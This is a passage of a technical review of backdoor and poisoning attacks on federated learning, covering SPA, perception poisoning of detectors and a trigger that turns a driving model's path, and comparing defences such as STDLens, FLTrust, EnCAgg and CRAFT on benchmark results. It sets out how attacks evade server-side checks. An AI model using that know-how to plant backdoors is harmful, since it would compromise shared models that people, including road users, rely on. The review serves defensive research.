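| SPA | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

SPA's attack success rate stayed above 98 per cent against all six defences tested, on three image datasets. In a separate run with three attackers and no defence, it was still above 90 per cent more than 900 rounds after the attackers left. A3FL lasted about as well, while the other attacks faded quickly.

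Much of SPA's success seems to depend on its optimised trigger. Without it, the success rate fell to 68 per cent, almost the same as the ordinary backdoor's. A3FL, the only comparable attack, also optimises its trigger. A noise pattern that fools the global model before any poisoning exploits a weakness the model already has, and honest training does not specifically target that weakness. Some of SPA's durability may therefore come from the trigger rather than from anything the attacker planted.

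Several backdoors in one model can also interfere with each other. Liu, Man and colleagues (2024), in *Act in Collusion*, gave three malicious clients different triggers and different target labels in a traffic-sign classifier. When the model learned a new backdoor, an earlier one often stopped working, because the clients' updates changed the model in conflicting ways. The paper's method reduces these conflicts and kept every backdoor's success rate above 80 per cent.

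### Ruining one class in a shared detector

An attacker can make a detector fail on all people without using a trigger. Chow and Liu introduced three such attacks on federated detectors in 2021 under the name perception poisoning. The malicious clients change only the labels in their own data and then train normally, so this is data poisoning. They can give people the wrong class, misplace their bounding boxes, or mark them as absent.

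*STDLens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measured the damage with 100 clients, of which ten were chosen at random in each of 200 rounds. The clients trained Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC, with plain averaging of their model updates. The table gives average precision for people as the share of malicious clients rises, and for cars at the highest share.

| Change to the labels of people | People, 5% malicious | People, 10% | People, 20% | Cars, 20% |
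|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 52.4 | 52.4 | 74.1 |
| Class changed to "potted plant" | 45.4 | 39.7 | 38.2 | 71.8 |
| Box shrunk | 35.8 | 23.5 | 18.1 | 72.8 |
| Object marked absent | 45.0 | 41.6 | 37.6 | 71.6 |

Shrinking the boxes did by far the most damage, cutting the score for people by two thirds. Marking people as absent lowered the score less, probably because a badly placed box counts as both a miss and a false positive, while an undetected person counts only as a miss.

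That ranking may not match the danger on a road. A car might still brake for a person whose box is too small, but not for one the detector has missed.

As with other attacks on a single class, the damage barely lowers mAP. Even shrinking the boxes lowers it by only 1.7 points if scores for the other 19 classes don't change. Per-class scores clearly show the damage, because the detector fails on ordinary pictures of people, but they would not reveal a backdoor.

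*PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) made a similar attack on industrial image classifiers harder to detect. A generator produces poisoned images of one class labelled as another, which makes the malicious models look less unusual. The attack still reduced the main task's accuracy by up to 8.87 per cent, which a factory might notice if it had an earlier model for comparison.

### How STDLens separates the malicious updates

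STDLens is also the name of Chow and colleagues' defence, which inspects the updates every ten rounds in three steps.

The method examines one class at a time, using the part of each client's update that belongs to the detector's output layer. It reduces those numbers to the two directions in which clients differ most, so each update becomes a point on a two-dimensional plot. The points form one dense group if nobody is attacking the class and at least two if the class is poisoned, because clients with false labels for people, for example, shift the "person" output in a different direction from the other clients.

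Chow and colleagues prove that the groups separate if the squared distance between their averages is at least

6φ²/m

where m is the share of malicious clients and φ² is an upper limit on how much the updates in either group vary in any direction. With 20 per cent of clients malicious, the averages must be about 5.5φ apart. With 5 per cent, they must be 11φ apart, so the guarantee is harder to meet when the attackers are few.

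Older defences assumed that the smaller group of clients was the malicious one. But the server picks clients at random, so attackers can outnumber honest clients in a round, and expelling the smaller group would then remove the honest ones. In one of Chow and colleagues' rounds, six of the ten clients were malicious. With 20 attackers among 100 clients, attackers should form a majority in about one round in 250.

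STDLens therefore next tracks each client's updates over time. A malicious client keeps training on the same false labels and tends to send similar updates, while an honest client's updates vary more. Suppose one client's points lie at 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 on the main axis of the map, and another's at 0.2, 1.4 and 0.5. The average step between consecutive points is 0.15 for the first client and 1.05 for the second. STDLens averages these step sizes over each group and marks the steadier group as suspicious.

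The last step handles clients whose updates fall between the groups. STDLens treats each group as a bell curve and, by default, accepts a classification only if the update is within three standard deviations of the group's centre. If the groups are centred at 0 and 10 with a standard deviation of 1, an update at 8 belongs to the upper group, while one at 5 belongs to neither. The server puts the sender of an update like the second on a watchlist and removes clients that land there repeatedly.

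### Tests of the defence

STDLens restored the score for people to at least 51.9 in every basic test on PASCAL VOC, compared with 52.4 without an attack. On INRIA, a set of pictures containing only people, it restored the score to between 61.3 and 62.0, slightly below the original 63.5.

It expelled every malicious client within 20 to 30 rounds and did not expel any honest ones. "Every" probably means every malicious client that had taken part, because a client has a 12 per cent chance of never being chosen in the first 20 rounds. Two or three of the 20 attackers would normally have sent nothing for the server to inspect by then.

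Two older methods also found all the attackers but expelled many honest clients with them. When the attackers marked people as absent, simple clustering expelled about 18 honest clients along with the 20 attackers, so only 53 per cent of those expelled were malicious. When the attackers shrank boxes, a method called spectral signatures expelled about 57 of the 80 honest clients, and only 26 per cent of those expelled were malicious. Expelling so many honest clients leaves the detector with much less good data to learn from.

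Chow and colleagues also tried attackers who adapt:

- Some behaved honestly 5 to 15 per cent of the time. Without a defence, the score for people fell as low as 22.4, and with STDLens it stayed above 51.5.
- Others poisoned only 60 or 80 per cent of their pictures. This blurred the boundary between the groups, but the server still identified all of them without a false alarm.
- In a third test, the attackers waited until round 100 before changing any labels. The server had expelled them all by round 130.

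False class labels lowered the score further when the attackers sometimes behaved honestly (to between 31.8 and 34.4) than when they poisoned constantly (to 38.2). Chow and colleagues note that this attack made the score swing widely during training, so differences of a few points may depend on when training stopped.

STDLens's results are strong against attackers who can only change labels, but honest clients were easy to recognise in these tests because Chow and colleagues split the pictures among them at random, which made their data alike. In a real fleet, a camera above a crowded crossing and one on a motorway would send different updates for "person" even if both were honest. A fixed camera might also send steady updates, which STDLens treats as suspicious.

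An attacker who controls the training software could also add random variation to its updates so that they change from round to round like an honest client's. Chow and colleagues assume that attackers can't do this. They also didn't test a backdoor with a trigger. Such a backdoor may change the output for "person" less, because the malicious client still trains on correctly labelled people.

### A red square that turns the car

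Garg, Jönsson and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving*, planted a trigger backdoor in a model that predicts a car's path from a camera image. The path consists of 17 points, so the attacker has no class label to change. Their Off-Track Attack pastes a red square, one-tenth of the image's height, at a random place in the image and bends the last five points of the correct path to the right.

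Four of 40 vehicles were malicious, and each poisoned 30 per cent of its pictures. The server chose ten vehicles per round for 30 rounds, so about 30 per cent of rounds should have had no attacker. The table shows the error in the predicted path, averaged over the last ten rounds.

| Defence | Error on normal pictures | Error with the red square | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.19 | 3.52 | 0.33 |
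| FLTrust | 3.01 | 3.40 | 0.39 |
| LFR | 2.92 | 3.31 | 0.39 |
| PCA Defence | 3.27 | 3.48 | 0.21 |
| LossFusion | 3.08 | 3.28 | 0.20 |
| Loss Defence | 2.99 | 3.18 | 0.19 |
| Multi-Krum | 3.24 | 3.30 | 0.06 |

LFR, Loss Defence and LossFusion use the server's pictures to reject vehicles that increase the error. Garg and colleagues first call Loss Defence and LossFusion effective against the attack, then conclude that no existing defence effectively countered it. The results better support the conclusion, since these defences reduced the trigger's effect by only about 40 per cent. The paper reports a difference of 0.33 for LFR, but the scores it gives differ by 0.39.

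Multi-Krum looks much better in the table, but Garg and colleagues reject it because its normal error is large and because the predicted path still turned in individual pictures they inspected. The normal error is a weak reason, since 3.24 is close to the undefended 3.19, so their case against Multi-Krum depends on the pictures. They also don't report the error of an unpoisoned model shown the red square, which could raise the error slightly just by covering part of the road.

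The same server checks worked well against FLStealth, an attack on general accuracy that trains a malicious model to make large errors while staying close to an honest one. With no defence, the error rose to more than 300 billion from about 3, but Loss Defence and LossFusion kept it near 3. An attack that raises the error on ordinary pictures also raises it on the server's pictures, where it can be detected, but a backdoor leaves that error low.

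In one photograph of a real road, a person held up a computer screen showing the trigger, and the model predicted a path to the right when the correct one went left. This result comes from a single picture, and nobody used the model's output to drive. The altered points also seem to lie roughly 95 to 155 metres ahead. A car at 50 km/h needs about seven seconds to cover 95 metres, and the model would make many new predictions in that time, so the trigger would have to stay in view.

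Garg and colleagues argue that if attackers get past the defence in a single round, every vehicle will have the backdoor from then on. Their experiment can't establish that, because the attackers kept taking part until the end. Ordinary backdoors faded in Zhu and colleagues' tests, which suggests that a backdoor planted in a single round would often fade too.

### Vehicles that train without a server

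Joint training can also protect a model from a backdoor. Demir, Erpek and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, simulated 100 vehicles that average their models directly with those of their neighbours. The model flags malicious messages among the safety messages that vehicles send one another. The trigger, a particular position written into a malicious message, makes the model accept that message as harmless.

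When one vehicle trained alone, poisoning 10 per cent of its data made the trigger work 94 per cent of the time. In federated training, poisoning ten vehicles brought the average success rate to just over 20 per cent, and reaching 90 per cent took 70 poisoned vehicles. The attackers only altered data and didn't scale up their updates or optimise the trigger, so the result shows how well diluting poisoned updates works against a simple attack.

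The damage can still spread despite dilution. *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025), a companion study of false labels, found that the errors spread through several vehicles in turn.

Demir and colleagues also had each vehicle discard training examples with unusual positions, which improved the detection of malicious messages by 38.8 per cent on average. This could help if someone has tampered with a vehicle's data, but an attacker who controls the vehicle's software could skip the check.

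### Could a few clients plant SPONGE or BLINDING?

No published study appears to have planted a scene-level backdoor such as SPONGE or BLINDING through federated clients. The closest work on detectors is *Port Smart Gate Ground Scale Line Pressure Detection using Federated Learning* (2023), which tested three triggers and three attack operations on a detector trained jointly by three port gates. It found the detector vulnerable, but with only three clients, one malicious gate would make up a third of the group.

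A scene-level backdoor would be harder to plant through federated learning. In Detector Collapse, the attacker trains the whole network to respond to the patch and uses it unchanged. In federated learning, the server averages the attacker's network with others that were never trained on the patch, so a response that depends on many layers working together may not survive. The attack also has to change predictions across the entire picture, which could require a large and conspicuous update.

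SPONGE and BLINDING change the training loss, so a client must control its own training software to use them. A client that can alter only its data would need false labels instead, such as pictures with the patch and no boxes. That may not be enough for Faster R-CNN, which Ma and colleagues found more resistant than one-stage detectors to poisoned data alone.

Other features of federated learning help the attacker. The server sends out the current model every round, so a malicious client can test the patch on it and adjust its next update. Honest clients keep improving the detector on clean pictures, which helps hide the backdoor. The backdoor's fading matters less if the attacker is active in the last rounds before the server releases the model.

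A defence such as STDLens might also examine the wrong part of the model. It compares updates to the output layer class by class, whereas much of a scene-level attack on Faster R-CNN would act on objectness in the region proposal network. But an attack on every class at once could leave traces in the updates for each class.

The driving experiment is the best available hint that such a backdoor is possible. A small square placed anywhere in the image changed the model's prediction about the whole scene, even though only a tenth of the vehicles were malicious. But that model outputs a single path of 17 points, while a detector would have to fail separately in thousands of regions, many of them far from the square.

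## Which federated defences hold up, and under what conditions?

No federated defence holds up against every attack. The strongest results come from defences that give the server extra information, such as trusted data or a few clients known to be honest. Most other defences weaken badly when honest clients have different data. Results from separate papers are hard to compare because each team chooses its own attacks, data and share of malicious clients. However, two benchmarks from 2025 ran many attacks and defences under the same conditions.

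### Seventeen defences under one protocol

Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested 17 defences against 15 attacks. They trained classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with similar or differing data across clients and updates sent after one training step or several, for a total of 2,040 settings. Eight of the attacks are meant to reduce the model's accuracy, a form of denial of service, and the other seven are meant to cause errors the attacker chooses, mostly through backdoors.

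The table gives the average accuracy under the eight attacks on accuracy (higher is better) and the average success rate of the seven targeted attacks (lower is better).

| Rule | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Targeted success, MNIST | Targeted success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62.4 | 57.2 | 76.7 | 57.9 |
| Median | 72.5 | 68.8 | 42.4 | 54.5 |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2 | 64.6 | 32.5 | 8.6 |
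| Norm bounding | 77.9 | 65.4 | 75.6 | 54.5 |
| DnC | 83.3 | 69.8 | 53.2 | 17.6 |
| FLAME | 76.6 | 67.4 | 22.2 | 17.9 |
| FLTrust | 92.0 | 72.0 | 18.8 | 46.3 |

FLTrust, which relies on trusted data at the server, did best against attacks meant to reduce accuracy, but targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 still succeeded in nearly half of cases. Multi-Krum stopped most targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST it protected accuracy less well than plain averaging. FLAME did fairly well in every comparison but was never the best.

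These averages probably overstate how well the defences work. A real attacker would pick whichever attack works best against the target server, and some of the attacks in the average hardly worked. One targeted attack succeeded only 5.1 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10, averaged over all the defences. Baruch and colleagues' attack left average accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 70.1 per cent, compared with 71.2 without an attack, while sending random noise lowered it to 50.3. Zhang, Liu and colleagues explain that the standard formula gave Baruch and colleagues' attack too small a shift for this dataset, so an attacker who tuned the shift by hand would do more damage.

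### What differing data does to the ranking

The next table shows accuracy under the same eight attacks on accuracy, first when clients have similar data and then when their data differ.

| Rule | MNIST, one training step | CIFAR-10, several steps |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 91.9 → 52.3 | 71.7 → 71.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 70.3 → 46.0 | 73.6 → 71.5 |
| DnC | 95.1 → 66.1 | 76.5 → 75.4 |
| FLAME | 94.4 → 55.0 | 75.3 → 68.0 |
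| FLTrust | 95.4 → 88.3 | 72.7 → 70.8 |

On MNIST, only FLTrust stayed close to its original accuracy. Without an attack, differences between clients' data lowered average accuracy only from 96.9 to 93.7 per cent, so the attackers caused most of the other defences' loss of accuracy.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence exists for clients with differing data. The MNIST results support this, but the CIFAR-10 results don't, since most of the rules in the table lost only a point or two. The researchers suggest that taking several training steps per update makes honest updates more stable and malicious ones easier to spot. Their conclusion therefore applies better to systems in which clients report after every step than to federated averaging, in which clients train for longer before reporting.

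### Backdoors under less convenient conditions

*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for backdoors only, run under conditions meant to resemble real deployments. One client in ten is malicious, and the server picks clients at random, so the attackers can't count on taking part together. They have no shared dataset and don't know the aggregation rule. They start attacking once the model has converged and continue for 300 rounds. In a separate test, all the malicious clients take part in a single round and amplify their updates.

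The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10. The IBA attack trains a small network to generate triggers that fool the current global model. The last column gives the accuracy of a model trained with each rule on the handwritten characters in FEMNIST, with no attack.

| Rule | Fixed trigger, repeated | Fixed trigger, one amplified round | IBA, repeated | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
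| Plain averaging | 58.2 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 74.8 |
| Median | 59.5 | 49.8 | 100.0 | 54.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 0.8 | 100.0 | 70.8 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 75.8 | 100.0 | 68.2 |
| Norm bounding | 48.9 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 73.3 |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3 | 0.0 | 60.8 | 27.9 |

Krum and the trimmed mean fail in opposite situations. Repeated poisoning produces only slightly unusual updates, so the trimmed mean keeps many of their values. Amplified updates are extreme enough for the trimmed mean to remove, but they resemble one another, so Krum tends to choose one of them.

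The robust learning rate reverses the change to any parameter on which too few clients agree. It has the best overall record against backdoors in the table, but it reduces the FEMNIST model to 27.9 per cent accuracy even without an attacker, which amounts to a denial of service. Its protection against the fixed trigger was also unsteady. The backdoor's success rate averaged 11.3 per cent over the last 30 rounds of the attack but reached 100 per cent in at least one round.

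Filtering updates does little against IBA because its triggers, like SPA's, can fool the model before any poisoning. At that stage, they worked on up to 60 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images. Dao and colleagues used Multi-Krum as a detector and gave it the number of malicious updates in each round. It found 81.8 per cent of IBA's updates, but the attack still succeeded every time.

The two benchmarks produced very different results for FLAME. It was among the best defences against targeted attacks in Zhang, Liu and colleagues' tests, but in BackFed the fixed trigger still worked 84.2 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10 when FLAME was used. Only 4.1 per cent of the updates that FLAME removed were malicious. Removing updates at random would have done better, since about 15 per cent were malicious in the rounds where attackers took part. Timing may be one reason, because FLAME groups updates by direction,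 and honest updates have less direction in common once a model has converged.

How well a defence works also depends on the dataset. DeepSight, a defence that infers from each update what kind of data the client trained on, caught 93.7 per cent of the malicious updates with a fixed trigger on FEMNIST but only 10.4 per cent on CIFAR-10.

### A small trusted dataset

With FLTrust, the server collects a small clean dataset and trains on it each round to produce its own update. It weights each client by the cosine similarity between the client's update and its own, which measures how closely their directions match, and sets negative similarities to zero. The server also rescales every client's update to the length of its own, so a client gains nothing by sending a huge update.

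Suppose the server's own update is (1, 0). One client sends (2, 0), which has a similarity of 1 and shrinks to (1, 0). Another sends (0.6, 0.8), with a similarity of 0.6. A malicious client sends (−50, 0), which has a similarity of −1 and gets no weight. The result is

[1 × (1, 0) + 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8)]/1.6 = (0.85, 0.3)

The example also shows two weaknesses. An attacker who sends (0.6, −0.8) gets the same weight as the honest client who sent (0.6, 0.8). And an honest client whose unusual data produce the update (0, 1) gets no weight, because the server's own data produce no update in that direction.

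*FLTrust* (2020) reports tests of its defence on six datasets, including against attacks adapted to it. Even with a large share of malicious clients, the models were as good as those that plain averaging produced without an attack. Later results are mixed. FLTrust had the highest accuracy in Zhang, Liu and colleagues' benchmark, where the attackers had not adapted to it and the server's data matched the clients'. In the tests of EnCAgg, a newer defence, two malicious clients out of 20 cut FLTrust's CIFAR-10 accuracy from 80.6 to 53.4 per cent, although they didn't know its aggregation rule.

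Dao and colleagues did not test FLTrust because it needs clean data at the server, which they consider incompatible with the privacy federated learning is meant to provide. That objection seems too strong, since an operator can collect its own examples without touching the clients' data. Making those examples representative is harder in practice. For an object detector, somebody would have to label images covering every kind of street, camera and weather in the clients' data.

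### Predicting what each client will send

The attacker in I-FMPA forecasts the next global model from past ones. FLDetector uses similar forecasts to detect attackers. According to *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025), it predicts each client's model from earlier models and flags clients whose actual models differ greatly from the predictions over several rounds.

Suppose the predictions for one parameter over three rounds are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. A client that sends 1.1, 0.8 and 0.9 is off by 0.1 each time. One that sends −1.0, 1.2 and −0.7 is off by an average of 1.27, so the server would flag it.

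In BackFed, FLDetector removed only 20 per cent of the malicious updates on CIFAR-10, and only 40 per cent of the updates it removed were malicious. Both figures were the same for all five backdoors, which suggests that FLDetector was removing the same clients whatever the attack. On FEMNIST, about 10.5 per cent of the updates it removed were malicious, which is no better than removing clients at random when a tenth of them are malicious.

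Random client selection probably explains much of FLDetector's failure on FEMNIST. The test had 3,550 clients and the server picked 30 in each of 100 rounds, so the average client took part less than once. FLDetector therefore had almost no history to base its predictions on. It might do better in a small federation where every client takes part in every round.

Dao and colleagues write that FLDetector harms the model by removing too many honest clients. The harm was slight on FEMNIST without an attack, where accuracy was 74.1 per cent with FLDetector and 74.8 per cent with plain averaging.

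*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) also found that FLDetector often missed malicious clients, and attributed this to differences in the clients' data. It proposes FLForensics, which tries to identify the malicious clients after an attack, starting from an input that the model got wrong. FLForensics had a detection accuracy of 1 or nearly 1 in every experiment, and on CIFAR-10 it flagged no honest clients as malicious. However, the server has to store past models and updates, and the method can only start once somebody has noticed a failure, which may be too late for a car.

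### Clusters around clients known to be honest

*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from at least two clients that the server's operator knows to be honest, so that it doesn't have to rely on an honest majority.

Each round, the server reduces the updates to points on a two-dimensional map, as STDLens does. It measures the distances between the known honest clients and uses one of the shorter ones as its search radius. Five such clients give ten distances, and the default is the second shortest. A clustering algorithm then joins points that have enough neighbours within that radius. The server keeps the cluster nearest the known honest clients and discards the others.

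At this stage the server also keeps isolated updates, because an honest client with unusual data may have no close neighbours. A small network generates artificial points around the edge of the honest cluster, and the server runs the clustering again. The server keeps the isolated updates that the artificial points connect to the cluster and removes the others. It then discards the artificial points and averages the remaining clients' full updates.

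The table lists accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, first under Baruch and colleagues' attack, then under Min-Max. FLGuardian, another clustering defence, examines the network layer by layer.

| Rule | No attack | 10% malicious | 60% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 82.0 | 37.1, 43.3 | 16.8, 15.6 |
| Krum | 73.5 | 73.3, 71.4 | 17.2, 17.1 |
| FLTrust | 80.6 | 56.5, 53.4 | 20.2, 19.0 |
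| FLGuardian | 81.4 | 80.4, 80.1 | 16.6, 16.6 |
| EnCAgg | 81.6 | 81.0, 80.6 | 80.7, 80.4 |

When 10 per cent of clients are malicious, EnCAgg is barely better than FLGuardian. Its main advantage is at 60 per cent, but most of the other rules assume an honest majority and could not be expected to work there. The comparison also lacks an obvious baseline, in which a server that already knows some honest clients averages only their updates. A malicious majority could not affect that average. How much EnCAgg improves on this baseline depends on how many clients the operator knows to be honest.

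In these tests the attackers didn't know the rule. In another test, they knew both the rule and the honest updates, and hid their changes in the many directions that the two-dimensional map leaves out. With 60 per cent of clients malicious, EnCAgg reached 94.7 per cent accuracy and the other methods between 69.7 and 76.1. The accuracies suggest that this test used MNIST. The attack was mild. Plain averaging still reached 73.1 per cent, whereas an existing attack on MNIST had cut it to 12.7 with the same share of malicious clients. A better-designed attack might do more damage, although Zhang, Yang and colleagues take the result as a sign that an attack can't be both hidden and strong.

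Other clustering defences use a period of training, rather than known clients, as their reference for honest updates. *GShield* (Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) learns what honest updates look like from the first rounds, which it assumes are free of attackers. An attacker who joins at the start could therefore teach the server to accept malicious updates.

### Looking at how updates compress

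Clients often compress their updates to save bandwidth, which loses some detail. CRAFT, a defence by Shome and Eiers, uses that loss to spot malicious updates. The server decompresses each update, puts them all on a common scale, then compresses and decompresses each one again. It does this itself so that malicious clients can't supply false measurements. It records five quantities: the relative error, the mean squared error, the change in direction, the change in the share of near-zero values, and how much smaller the file became.

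Each client is now a point in a five-dimensional space. The server finds the client that needs the smallest radius to take in a majority of all clients and uses that client as the centre. If d is another client's distance from the centre divided by that radius, its weight is

1/[1 + (2d)⁴]

A client halfway to the edge has a weight of 0.5, one at the edge about 0.06, and one three radii away less than 0.001. The server then takes the weighted median of the original decompressed updates.

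In the main tests, nine of 25 clients were malicious and all clients had similar data. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under three of the six attacks.

| Rule | Baruch and colleagues | Min-Max | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 52.3 | 19.4 | 10.0 |
| Krum | 23.7 | 17.7 | 57.4 |
| DnC | 57.3 | 58.8 | 54.3 |
| CRAFT | 58.8 | 57.8 | 56.7 |

CRAFT's advantage over DnC is consistency and convenience more than higher accuracy. Across three datasets and six attacks, CRAFT was best in seven of 18 cases and never more than 1.7 points behind the best defence. DnC was best in eight cases but fell up to 3.7 points behind in others. Unlike DnC, CRAFT doesn't need an estimate of the number of attackers.

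The original tests of PoisonedFL did not include DnC. In the tests here, DnC withstood the attack on all three datasets, but the result might differ over thousands of rounds.

Shome and Eiers also ran a smaller test in which the clients' data differed. As the differences grew, the malicious clients' total weight under Min-Max rose from 0.28 to 1.21 per cent, still far below the 36 per cent they would have under plain averaging. But honest clients with unusual data can lose influence too, so a low weight for attackers doesn't guarantee a good model.

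The evaluation also included an attacker who knew the defence and could simulate it, but could change only the strength of one existing attack. This made little difference on CIFAR-10, but on Fashion-MNIST it lowered accuracy further, and the malicious clients' weight occasionally jumped. The test provides little evidence about how the defence would handle an attacker who designs an update to compress like an honest one.

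### How many malicious clients are realistic?

The share of clients that the attacker controls varies widely between experiments. It is 10 per cent in BackFed, 20 per cent in the main tests of I-FMPA, 36 per cent for CRAFT and up to 60 per cent in the main tests of EnCAgg. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues challenged such figures in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), arguing that attackers can compromise only a very small share of the clients in a production system and that the server rarely picks those clients, so simple defences are enough.

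This is plausible for a network of phones. Suppose one phone in 1,000 is compromised and the server picks 100 phones each round. About nine rounds in ten then include no compromised phones. If the server also limits the length of each update, a lone attacker can move the average by at most a hundredth of that limit. If 20 per cent of the phones were malicious, a typical round would include about 20 of them working together.

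BackFed partly supports the argument. Norm bounding, one of the simplest defences, completely stopped the amplified single-round attack. It was much less effective against malicious clients that participated repeatedly, a scenario Shejwalkar and colleagues consider unrealistic. Zhang, Liu and colleagues object that the 2021 study covers only model poisoning by small numbers of clients and leaves the effect of larger groups unclear.

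Small federations are the clearest exception. If five hospitals train a model together, one compromised hospital makes up 20 per cent of the clients and takes part in every round. Hospitals also tend to have different patients and equipment, which weakens many aggregation rules. Breaking into a hospital's systems would be harder than infecting a phone, but a successful attacker would control a much larger share of the clients.

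Fake clients also weaken the argument, because registering an account may be far cheaper than breaking into somebody's device. In a system with a million honest phones, an attacker would need about 1,000 fake ones to make up 0.1 per cent of clients and 250,000 to make up 20 per cent. Whether that is feasible depends mainly on how well the operator checks that each account belongs to a genuine device.

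The evidence on low participation is less decisive than it looks. PoisonedFL still worked when only 1 per cent of clients took part in each round, which answers the objection that malicious clients would rarely be selected, but a sixth of the clients in those tests were fake. Chen and colleagues controlled accuracy closely with 1 per cent of clients malicious, which is hard to explain.

A low share of malicious clients is much less reassuring for backdoors than for attacks on overall accuracy, since SPA needed only one malicious client among 100. Testing with 20 per cent malicious clients is reasonable for small federations and for systems where fake accounts are easy to create, but it probably exaggerates the danger of attacks on overall accuracy in a large network of verified phones.

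### When the server can't see individual updates

An individual update can reveal information about the client's data, so some systems use secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of the updates. In a simple version, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number. One client adds it to its update and the other subtracts it.

Suppose clients A, B and C have updates of 2, 1 and −1. A and B agree on 70, A and C on −20, and B and C on 40.

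| Client | Update | What it sends |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 + 70 − 20 = 52 |
| B | 1 | 1 − 70 + 40 = −29 |
| C | −1 | −1 + 20 − 40 = −21 |

The three messages add up to 2, the same as the three updates, but none of them reveals an update. If A maliciously replaced its 2 with −200, the server would receive a total of −200 and could not trace it to A.

Secure aggregation blocks most of the defences described so far. Krum, the median, DnC, FLAME, FLTrust, EnCAgg and CRAFT all compare individual updates, and FLDetector and STDLens also need to follow each client over time. Dao and colleagues state that the server in their benchmark can see every update, so their results don't apply to a system with secure aggregation. Clients who want both privacy from the server and protection from one another may have to give up some of each, a trade-off that Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues highlight in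 their survey.

Some checks still work when updates are hidden. Clients can test the finished model and vote on it, as in BaFFLe. They can also show that a hidden update is within a length limit by using zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the data behind it. Such a limit would stop the −200 but, like norm bounding, it doesn't restrict the update's direction.

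A compromise is to add up the updates in small groups and have the server compare the group totals. If 5 per cent of clients are malicious, about 77 per cent of random groups of five contain no attacker, so the median of the totals should be sound. At 20 per cent, only about a third of the groups are clean, so the median is no longer protected by an honest majority. Larger groups would protect privacy better but contain attackers more often.

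Zhang, Liu and colleagues' benchmark includes a related method called bucketing, which averages random groups of updates and then applies Krum to the averages. It is meant to cope with data that differs between clients rather than to hide updates. Under the attacks on accuracy, it scored 38.5 per cent on MNIST and 41.1 per cent on CIFAR-10, the lowest of any method on both datasets and well below plain averaging.
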